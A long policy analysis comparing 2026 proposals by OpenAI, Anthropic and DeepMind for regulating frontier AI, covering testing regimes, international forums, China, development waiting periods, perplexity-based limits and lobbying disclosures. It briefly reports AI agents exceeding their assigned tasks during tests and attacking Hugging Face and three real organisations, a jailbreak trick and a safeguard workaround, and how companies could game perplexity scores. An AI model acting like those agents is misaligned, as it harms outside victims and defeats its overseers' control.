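OpenAI, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), and Anthropic, in the proposal it released with Amodei's essay on 10 June, both asked for binding rules. They disagreed about what should happen when a model fails its tests.

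| Question | OpenAI, 2 June | Anthropic, 10 June |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | The most capable, with the threshold to be set later | Those above a threshold of computing power |
| Which risks? | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, misalignment, loss of control and progress towards recursive self-improvement | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three |
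| Who tests? | CAISI before release, and private assessors certified by CAISI at intervals | A government agency, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects |
| Can the government stop a release? | No | Yes, and it can reverse one |
| What happens to state laws? | Federal law overrides those on the same risks | Amodei's essay makes no request |
| What about other countries? | Democracies develop compatible rules and share methods | Democracies form a coalition that shares chips and denies them to adversaries |

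In March 2025 OpenAI wanted federal testing to be "purely voluntary", with protection from liability for companies that took part. Fifteen months later it wanted the law to require evaluations and annual audits, with "enforceable consequences" for companies that failed to comply and no blanket protection from liability. That puts OpenAI at step 3 of the commitment scale. OpenAI still opposed a system of prior approval, which Altman had told Senator Cruz in 2025 would be "disastrous". Under the new plan, CAISI would recommend safeguards but neither approve nor block a release.

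Amodei wanted the opposite and took the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as his model. An airliner cannot carry passengers until the FAA has certified its design, and the agency can ground it afterwards. He wanted a regulator to have similar power over AI models, but only for the four risks in Anthropic's proposal and with safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

Aviation also shows the risk of relying on companies to certify their own products. The FAA had let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Any AI regulator would also be tempted to rely on developers, because developers employ most of the experts. Anthropic's alternative of private testers inspected by the government would avoid that reliance only if the testers did not depend on developers for their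 income.

Amodei thought stricter measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, if AI systems came to look less like aircraft and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials". He didn't say what evidence would show that this had happened. Even so, Anthropic was now asking for a regulator that could act before a model reached the public. This went further than its position in 2024, when it asked California not to penalise companies for poor precautions before any harm had happened.

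### What OpenAI's plan leaves open

Khan (2026) examines what each provision of OpenAI's plan would need in order to work. Her markup, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, borrows the plan's title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The table gives her main findings.

| Provision | What the plan settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Federal law replaces state laws on "the same frontier safety risks" | Where those risks end and ordinary consumer protection begins |
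| Evaluation before release | CAISI tests the model but cannot block it | The threshold, the methods and the length of the deadline |
| Annual audits | The developer hires an independent auditor | Common standards, and where enough qualified auditors would come from |
| Transparency reports | Developers publish them and remove secrets | What they must contain, and who settles disputes about removals |
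| Incident reports | Developers must report critical incidents | What counts as critical |
| Liability | No blanket protection | What standard of care applies, and who can sue |

These gaps could take years to fill. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Khan notes that four years later, the government still had not settled which incidents companies must report. Measuring recursive self-improvement or loss of control is even harder, because researchers have no agreed method for either.

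Khan worries most that Congress will override state laws before the federal tests are ready. Congress could override those laws with a sentence, but building the tests would take years. If the override came first, SB 53 would lose its force before anything could replace it. OpenAI's text says that preemption should come once the federal framework is "in place". That could mean the day Congress passes a law or the day CAISI can test a model, and Congress would have to choose the second meaning to avoid the gap.

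The weakest part of the plan is its deadline for tests. If CAISI does not finish in time, for lack of staff or computers for example, the developer may release its model without penalty, so the test would bind companies least when CAISI was busiest. A draft bill by the House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would give the agency about $100 million a year, but the agency would have to compete with the developers' salaries for the same experts. OpenAI reasonably worries that an agency with no deadline could block a model just by being slow. Khan's alternative, a time-limited extension, would address that concern without automatically allowing release when CAISI missed the deadline.

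OpenAI wants CAISI to write the tests with the developers, using measurements that the developers supply. Khan argues that a neutral law resting on benchmarks written by the industry is "in effect, an industry regime". She also doubts that the country needs a new profession of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier developers and the government could test them directly.

Much of this criticism also applies to Anthropic's plan. A regulator that can block a release needs better measurements than one that only publishes its findings, because a company that loses months of sales will challenge the decision in court. Anthropic's plan is the stronger commitment, but it depends even more on tests that don't yet exist.

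In June, OpenAI disagreed with the White House on AI safety policy. Trump's order gave a leading role to the National Security Agency, whereas OpenAI wanted a civilian body in charge (SiliconANGLE, *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety*, 2026). OpenAI also asked for the law to require evaluations, which Trump had just ruled out, so it was not merely endorsing what the government had decided.

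### From an agency to a forum

OpenAI asked for much less on international rules. The June plan says democracies should develop compatible safety rules and trusted ways to share information. It also says the network of national AI safety institutes could eventually help governments check whether others are keeping agreed safeguards. This is the closest the plan comes to the agency Altman had mentioned in Delhi.

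On 17 June Altman, Amodei and Hassabis joined G7 leaders for a closed lunch at their summit in Évian, France. Altman asked for "an international forum for discussion" that would set accepted standards for testing and give impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, according to Axios' *New global order* (2026). He proposed in the Financial Times on 1 July that the United States lead it. As an incentive, he added, the forum would make AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

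In just over four months, Altman had gone from proposing an agency like the IAEA, which sends out inspectors, to proposing a forum that discusses standards. A country that wanted American models would still have a reason to accept the forum's rules, much as American developers accept EU rules to gain access to the EU market. But the forum would control access to the models only if the American government let it, and in the month before Altman's article that government had cut off foreign users of two models without consulting anyone.

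Hassabis set out his own plan on 14 July. He wanted a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Developers would at first share models with the body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reports that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development if it found major risks. Hassabis told Axios that he hoped the body would be at work before the end of the year and that the administration's reaction had been "very positive".

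The Trump administration may already have been receptive to Hassabis's idea. Fortune (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop a similar proposal, which Trump's chief of staff was reviewing. FINRA has power because American law requires most stockbrokers to belong to it. Hassabis's body would lack that power until Congress or an agency made membership compulsory, so his plan starts at step 2. It is still the most explicit of the three plans about slowing development. Government supervision might also ease the legal problem that competitors who agree among themselves to delay their products can look like a cartel.

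Brookings (2026) argued that the G7 should accept the executives' offer only if governments and civil society helped write the standards and the results were enforceable. The leaders adopted nine declarations at the summit, none of which mentioned the Hiroshima process, under which the G7 had issued its voluntary code for developers in 2023.

The American government became more willing to talk. In February it had totally rejected global governance, but by 17 June Trump and senior officials were discussing an American-led effort to coordinate global AI standards, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). But only a working-level adviser represented the government at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July. It seems to have objected more to others leading international standards than to the standards themselves.

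### Keeping a lead and seeking an agreement

None of the three proposals gave China a part in making the rules. According to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026), a source told CNBC that Amodei had said at the G7 lunch that China should be excluded from cooperation on model access and the chip trade. Anthropic had given its reasons a month earlier in its paper on 2028, saying that it wanted the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China and that safety dialogue with Chinese experts would go best from that position.

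Amodei had already argued in 2025 that a large lead would leave American developers time for caution. The paper adds that governments would hesitate to regulate in a close race, and that a lead would give Washington leverage over Beijing. It also says that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories, it reports, had published any safety evaluations. It also reports that when CAISI used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

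Anthropic thinks the lead depends on computing power. It cites an estimate that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It says Chinese laboratories have kept up by smuggling chips, renting them in other countries, and training their own models on answers collected from American models through fraudulent accounts. Anthropic wants governments to stop all three practices.

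Critics of export controls argue that scarcity forces Chinese companies to invent more efficient methods and build their own chip industry. Anthropic replies that discovering better methods also takes computing power, and that China was spending heavily on chips years before the controls. The reply is persuasive about the past few years. But by the paper's own account, Chinese developers were only several months behind after three and a half years of controls, so a lead of up to two years looks ambitious.

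Securing a lead before negotiating would also leave little time for talks. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, the same year by which it hopes to have secured the lead. Serious talks from a position of strength would then begin just as the most dangerous systems arrived. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened more than three years after Eisenhower proposed it, while there might be only months to reach an AI agreement.

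There is also little historical evidence that a large lead produces agreements. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, when it alone had the bomb, and the Soviet Union refused. The first treaty limiting the two countries' long-range missiles came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. Other things had also changed by then, including that each side could count the other's launchers by satellite. The two cases suggest that a country far behind is reluctant to accept limits that would keep it behind, but they can't settle the matter.

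A lead is compatible with the expert dialogue that Anthropic supports (step 1 on the scale). It is much harder to combine with a binding agreement, because China would want something in return, most obviously an easing of the chip controls. The paper mentions leverage but names nothing that the United States would give up. Amodei hoped that the whole world might eventually join his coalition, but each country would still keep "full authority over its own affairs", which rules out an international inspector who could overrule a government.

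Neither Altman's plan nor Hassabis's makes clear why China would go along with it. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* raised this problem with an American standards body. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed and which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. Governments that disliked an American forum would soon have an alternative.

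### What governments did

On 12 June, two days after Amodei asked for a power to block unsafe models, the US government issued an export-control order covering two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred access by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the method essentially involved asking the model to read a particular set of computer code and fix the flaws in it. According to Anthropic, the demonstration it reviewed revealed a few minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders can't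 judge whether Anthropic was right.

The episode shows why Amodei wanted limits on the blocking power he proposed. Hacking is one of the four risks in Anthropic's proposal, so a regulator under that proposal might also have examined Fable 5. But it would have needed a third-party assessment and had to follow a process set by law. In late June, according to DW, officials let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic restored access to both models on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls.

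The new policy also affected OpenAI, which limited the launch of GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reports that both companies disliked case-by-case treatment and were pressing the administration to write down a process for reviewing new models. By then the government was already restricting their releases, and a written rule might well be less of a burden than unpredictable orders. Their enthusiasm for one in late June is therefore weaker evidence of concern about safety than the proposals they had published before the order.

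Meanwhile, states kept adding duties for developers. Illinois's SB 315 requires independent checks on some of what frontier developers disclose. This restores part of California's SB 1047, which OpenAI had opposed in 2024 and which California replaced with SB 53, dropping the annual audits. OpenAI approved of the Illinois bill, and its June plan treated SB 315 as a foundation for federal law. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, listed independent audits among the essential elements of a national standard. He also told states not to go much further and to leave national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts.

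Anthropic supported the Illinois bill too. Developers can accept this kind of audit more easily than a test they might fail. Under OpenAI's federal version, the auditor would check whether a company had followed its own safety framework, as Khan points out, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

The strongest new powers went to the European Commission, which on 2 August became able to enforce the AI Act's duties on the makers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, impose fines and, where it judges this necessary, require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This is close to what Amodei wanted in Washington and goes beyond what OpenAI would allow CAISI. EU legislators had agreed on these powers by 2024, so the companies' 2026 proposals cannot have prompted them. The EU also loosened part of the Act, putting off its obligations for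 high-risk uses by 16 months, as Tanner and colleagues note.

Two disclosures that summer exposed a weakness in the American proposals. METR found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack on the model-sharing company Hugging Face in July, during a test of their hacking abilities. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April.

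These agents did damage during testing, so a rule that applies only when a company releases a model would not have stopped them. OpenAI's plan for periodic assessments would have come closer to stopping them, since assessors would also have looked at how developers use and monitor their models internally. But those assessors would have reported to CAISI, which could not have ordered a company to stop. The incidents gave developers a reason to consider limits on development itself, and Amodei discussed such limits in his September essay.

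## September to December 2026: calls for limits and the answers of governments

In September 2026 the heads of the leading developers began to discuss limits on how fast they build AI, as well as on what they release. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, repeating the main request of its June plan. Three days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* and asked the whole industry, Anthropic included, to slow down. By the end of November both companies had made further proposals, and the White House had signed a voluntary accord with six companies and opened a dialogue with Beijing. Congress had still not passed any limit on developing AI.

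### Amodei's three steps

Amodei gave two reasons for hardening his position, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Companies increasingly use AI to build its successors, and in July OpenAI's agents had exceeded their assigned task and attacked Hugging Face. He warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could build lasting botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That forecast is more useful than a general expression of concern because anyone can check it in September 2027.

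He did not want companies to stop training. He hoped that slowing down would buy "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and that developers would use the time to improve alignment (getting systems to act on human intentions), to study what happens inside models and to test them. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a permanent team of outside evaluators nearly the same access as an employee. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model.
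2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China's, while keeping their controls on chip exports.

Amodei acknowledged that some of the coordination in the second step was "legally challenging" and would need government support. He expected legislation to be slow, so he wanted companies to set standards voluntarily in the meantime. The evaluators matter most to such voluntary standards, because no developer will hold back for long if it suspects its rivals of cheating.

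Anthropic took the first step by itself. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, six researchers from METR have had access to new Claude models similar to that of employees since mid-October. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the developers have not given evaluators everything "employee-like access" implies, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect. Evaluators can also only report problems, and nobody outside the company can yet order it to stop.

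### What the other executives agreed to

Altman replied the same day. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. He promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that laboratories could not deal with the risks alone and needed common standards and closer cooperation with governments, according to Outlook Business.

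Musk wrote "Dario is right", but then took back much of that agreement. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Amodei had asked for slower development, and withholding finished models would not have prevented the July attack.

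Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis also expressed support. Yet Freedom Bunker counted four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November, and a Google manager had said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Hassabis's agreement in September had no visible effect on Google's products by November, though this doesn't prove bad faith, because Google had presumably trained most of those models before Amodei wrote.

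Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, implying on 15 September that the industry had no need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed a Muse model over its own safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His position was consistent with Meta's past resistance to outside rules. Of the four executives, only Altman promised anything new.

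On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council. Altman said that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The Council can pass resolutions that bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them. Asking the Council for shared standards does not commit a company to any particular text, and no vote was expected.

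### Washington and Beijing answer

Trump refused to slow down. Alberto quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." Axios reports his view of regulation in the title of *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026).

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for safety. He called the accord "morally binding" and vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. He could say both because the accord has no legal force. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argued that this kind of self-regulation amounts to no regulation.

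That goes too far, since an auditor may find things that a company would rather hide. But the accord belongs at step 2 of the commitment scale, with the White House commitments of 2023. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) noted that the accord recommended steps similar to the embedded evaluators Amodei had proposed. The government had taken up the part of his plan that companies could carry out voluntarily and left out the limit on pace.

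The American and Chinese governments also partly answered the third step. Around Xi Jinping's state visit in late September, they agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on regular talks, which the Americans called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Amodei welcomed the channel. It could be useful even between rivals, because if an AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a foreign network, the victims may mistake it for a state attack.

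A meeting in Shenzhen followed on 19 November. The Geneva talks of 2024 had ended without a date for another round, so a second contact within two months was progress, though still within step 1. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, written after the November midterm elections, Wiblin treats an American push for an AI treaty with China as something that might happen one day.

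### Two proposals on 30 November

On 30 November Amodei outlined a federal law based on five principles. A few hours later Altman and Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future* for OpenAI. Both texts call for limits on development, but they differ on almost all the details a law would have to specify.

| Question | Amodei | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What is limited? | Training, internal use and release of models without adequate safeguards, and the use of new models to build their successors | How capable superintelligence becomes relative to people |
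| By what measure? | Risk assessments, tests, capability levels and a waiting period in days | Perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations |
| Who enforces it? | A US government agency, helped by authorised private testers | Not stated |
| What do other states do? | Democracies coordinate, then seek agreement with China while keeping chip controls | Not stated, beyond a remark that countries have a growing stake in AI |
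| What has the company given up? | At least six weeks of pretraining time, some releases and some staff time for research on capabilities | Training time during its September pause, and the secrecy of its perplexity scores |

Amodei's outline is the stronger request and goes further than his request in June, when he wanted a regulator that could block or reverse a release. He now wanted it to be able to stop training and internal use as well, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains. Companies would have to assess the risks before training a frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. These requirements would cover the period in which the summer's attacks took place.

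He also wanted the federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. Companies that obeyed it would remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness. OpenAI's June plan, by contrast, would have overridden state laws on the same risks. Leaving states free to write stricter rules would be an odd choice if Anthropic mainly wanted protection from such rules.

OpenAI's post is harder to classify. Altman and Brockman wrote that progress past each capability threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". This could mean that a government should check the demonstration, which is the kind of prior approval that Altman called "disastrous" in 2025 and that OpenAI ruled out in June, or it could mean an agreement among companies, which would be another voluntary commitment. Constantin points out that they did not say where the first limit should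 lie, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*. The post gives no reason to move OpenAI above step 3, where its June plan had put it.

Some critics wanted much more than either company. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Amodei thinks stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Mowshowitz asked him to separate those two claims and say whether he would favour a pause that every country joined. The answer would matter for a treaty, since someone whose only objection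 is that China would not stop should welcome a verified agreement in which it did.

### How a waiting period would work

Amodei's most original request is a delay between finishing a model and using it to build the next one. Congress would set the delay at about 60 to 90 days for any model that is much more capable than its predecessors, and an agency could extend it. This would give people time to test the new model and study its behaviour. He compared the delay to a control rod slowing the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026).

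If AI one day does nearly all AI research and each model can design a better successor in a week, there could be fifty generations in a year without a rule. A 90-day wait would allow at most four, and a 60-day wait at most six. Anthropic's own 14-day version would allow up to 26, so people would have far less time to notice that something had gone wrong.

For the same reason, the rule would burden developers fairly little today. They take months to build a model anyway, and during the wait they could keep using the previous one for research. They would lose the extra help the new model could have given them over two or three months, and that loss grows as AI does more of the work. Supporting such a rule is easier while the loss is small, which makes Amodei's support somewhat less informative, but this may also be the best time to pass one.

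A statute would have to settle some difficult definitions. Developers often improve a model in many small steps after its main training, and a company could claim that none of these steps produced a new frontier model. Anthropic exempts safety and security research from its 14-day rule. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, objects that the company itself decides which work counts as safety and security research and which counts as capabilities research. The distinction is blurred, since a model that is good at finding faults in training code helps with both.

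A waiting period could also erode the American lead over China. Amodei wrote that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If each 90-day wait delayed American companies by the full 90 days, two waits would use up a six-month lead. The actual delay would be smaller, because other research would continue, but this risk explains why he combines the speed limit with tighter chip controls. Applying the waiting period in both countries would remove the problem, but each government would need a way to know when the other's developers had finished a model and what they were using it for.

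### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI proposed a measure, whereas Amodei proposed a delay. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). To score it, researchers show it text it has not seen in training and record the probability *p* it gave to each token that came next. The log-perplexity is the average of −log *p*. Lower scores are better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score zero.

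Pachocki published OpenAI's scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) on 22 November, although they show competitors where the company stands. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives several of the scores. The middle column below converts each score into the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain, assuming natural logarithms.

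| Log-perplexity | Equally likely choices | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Major new abilities in hacking and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Not yet reached. OpenAI expects new abilities but cannot say which |

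Small improvements in the score have come with large changes in what models can do, and nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki therefore wants developers to agree on a score they will not pass until they can monitor their models better. One possible milestone is a successor to today's main monitoring method, which relies on a monitor reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He warns that AI could bring a rush of advances in training methods "as soon as 2027", faster than monitoring is likely to improve.

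A limit based on perplexity has a clear advantage over the computing-power thresholds that the EU and California use, because it does not go out of date as training becomes more efficient. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) made this point but doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure for pacing.

Pachocki himself listed four weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* reproduces:

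- Developers use different training data and different test texts, so their scores are hard to compare.
- The score does not correspond to any particular task that people care about.
- It misses progress made after the first stage of training. Step-by-step reasoning makes models much more capable without improving their perplexity at all.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text is unpredictable. As models approach that floor, ever smaller gains will mean ever larger jumps in ability.

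The third weakness is the most serious for a rule. A company could stop just short of the limit and keep making its model more dangerous by other means. OpenAI's answer is to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, but the rule would then depend heavily on those evaluations, and governments have not agreed on them either.

Companies normally want to score well on tests, but a company near a limit would want its model to look worse than it is. It could also cheat, by choosing a text that its model predicts badly. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's figures come from its internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also considers scores from different laboratories not directly comparable. An inspector could get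 round this by testing every model on the same secret text, but would need access to the models. Perplexity might therefore one day help to enforce an international limit, but only one at step 5.

### Is Anthropic's delay a sales pitch?

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining. Tech Trenches treats the announcement as advertising. Outsiders never saw the original schedule, won't see when training starts, and can't judge whether the security work is finished. Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. It also kept selling new products, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei first called for a slowdown, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before the listing.

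The prospectus supports Anthropic's case. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so the company very probably did postpone something, as Tech Trenches accepts. Anthropic also listed the delay among the risks to investors, which makes it less likely that the disclosure was meant as advertising. Its shares rose by at least 5% on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors judged the delay.

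There is other evidence that Anthropic is using the time. According to Mynavi News, it has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. Punto Informatico reports that it had found over 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Anthropic also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. These figures all come from Anthropic, though METR's evaluators may be able to check some of them.

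The cost of the six-week delay is uncertain. The gaps between American developers are small, and Google kept releasing models through the autumn. Anthropic had also reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of which it could not cancel, so it had to pay for its chips whether or not it trained on them. But it could recover part of the loss by using idle training chips to serve customers. The delay is a costly signal, though probably less costly than six weeks of complete inactivity would be.

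The suspicion that Anthropic wants to bind its rivals is harder to dismiss, because Amodei openly says he wants to. OpenAI gave a similar reason for shared standards, saying it had paused in September "at a real competitive cost" without knowing whether other laboratories were as careful. The motive may not matter much to a forecaster, because a company that has already accepted a competitive disadvantage by delaying has a practical reason to lobby for a law that imposes the same delay on its competitors.

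### Which of the answers bind anyone

The only proposals from this period with a good chance of becoming law soon were about chips. Members of Congress were negotiating over whether to add three export-control bills to the annual defence legislation, which they had to pass before the end of 2026. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that the bills would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad, restrict the chipmaking equipment that China can buy, and ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bills.

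Like the earlier chip controls, these measures would limit a rival's supplies, not what American developers build, so they do not count as a step towards binding limits on AI development. The tracking bill could still help enforce such limits later, because inspectors looking for large training runs need to know where the chips are.

Britain has proposed a Manchester Compact with four guardrails. It binds nobody, and it would reach step 4 or 5 only if governments turned the guardrails into treaty obligations. Likewise, courts can't enforce the Dumfries House Principles until a law or a treaty adopts them.

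| Government answer | Status | Binding on frontier developers? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord, 29 September | Signed by Trump and six companies | No |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Agreed in September, with a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November | No |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed by Britain | No |
| Dumfries House Principles | A statement of principles | No |
| Three export-control bills | Under negotiation in Congress | Not on how they develop AI, even if passed |
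| Casar and Sanders's ban on superintelligence | A bill | Only if passed |

A binding federal law became more likely in November, when Democrats won both houses of the Congress that meets in January. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders have joined calls for an AI bill. The outline Amodei published is more relevant than a similar text would have been a year earlier, because legislators might now use it.

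Trump can still veto a bill. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs to pass the Senate, but overriding a veto takes 67 votes there and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted to override, 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives would have to join them. It may be easier to attach AI rules to legislation that the president would find hard to refuse, as with the chip bills.

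## What lobbying filings and campaign money show, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI proposed an international AI agency in 2023, and by late 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for limits on AI development. Their lobbying filings partly show what they raised with federal officials in between. Three filings from late 2025 and the first half of 2026 contain 46 entries on the issues the two companies had lobbied on, and none of them named an international agreement or body.

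### What a company must disclose

US law requires a company to register if it employs a lobbyist and spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. The Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines a lobbyist as someone who contacts members of Congress, their staff or senior executive officials more than once for a client, and spends at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over any three months. Each quarter, a registered company reports its lobbying spending to the nearest $10,000, the issues it raised, and the houses of Congress and agencies it contacted.

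The company also names its own lobbyists and any senior government posts they have held in the past 20 years. For the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed three new lobbyists, one of whom had been President Biden's liaison to the Senate.

The total covers more than lobbyists' pay. If Sam Altman flies to Washington to press a senator about a bill, OpenAI has to count his ticket and part of his salary. But it doesn't have to name him as a lobbyist unless he spends at least a fifth of his time lobbying, so the filing wouldn't show that he went.

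In its lobbying filings, a company can leave out its position on a bill, which officials it met, and how it divided its spending among issues. The reported spending total usually excludes lobbying of state and foreign governments. The law also exempts testimony to Congress and replies to public consultations, so neither Altman's request for a licensing agency in 2023 nor the companies' submissions to the White House in March 2025 counted as lobbying contacts. Filings also don't name former officials who only advise a company on strategy without contacting officials themselves.

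Companies differ in how much detail they give in their lobbying filings. According to guidance from the Clerk of the House, a bill number alone is not enough, because a reader should be able to understand the specific issue from the filing itself. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 describes everything the company discussed in one area as "Artificial intelligence, copyright". That seems to fall short of the standard, but the guidance has no legal force.

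### Why the totals are hard to compare

A company can report its lobbying spending under either of two definitions. Method A uses the definition in the lobbying law, which covers only federal lobbying. Method C uses the tax code's definition, which also includes state lobbying and appeals to the public but covers fewer executive officials. For example, the cost of placing advertisements that urge people to call their senators counts under Method C but not under Method A.

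Infobae (2026) reports that Nvidia uses the tax law's definition of lobbying, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic use the one in the lobbying law. Nvidia spent $2.15 million in the third quarter of 2026 and Anthropic spent $2.11 million, but because the definitions differ, these figures don't show which company lobbied the federal government more.

Lobbying totals can also count the same money twice. A company with its own lobbyists must include its payments to outside lobbying firms in its filings, and those firms report the same fees in theirs. Ithildin, an anonymous research site, adds the two together to get about $6.95 million for OpenAI from late 2023 to the end of 2025. OpenAI's own filings total $5.01 million, which should already include the firms' fees.

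A similar mistake may explain a discrepancy in the figures for the third quarter of 2026. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at $7.5 million, but the three companies' filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods, but each company's method is already reflected in the amount it reports, so it wouldn't explain why the total differs from the sum of the filings. Adding the outside firms' filings would produce a gap like this one.

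Figures for OpenAI's first year of lobbying also conflict. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* cites a Financial Times figure of $380,000 for 2023. OpenAI registered its own lobbyists only that October and reported $260,000 in its single filing for the year. The difference may again be fees that outside firms reported.

### What the companies spent

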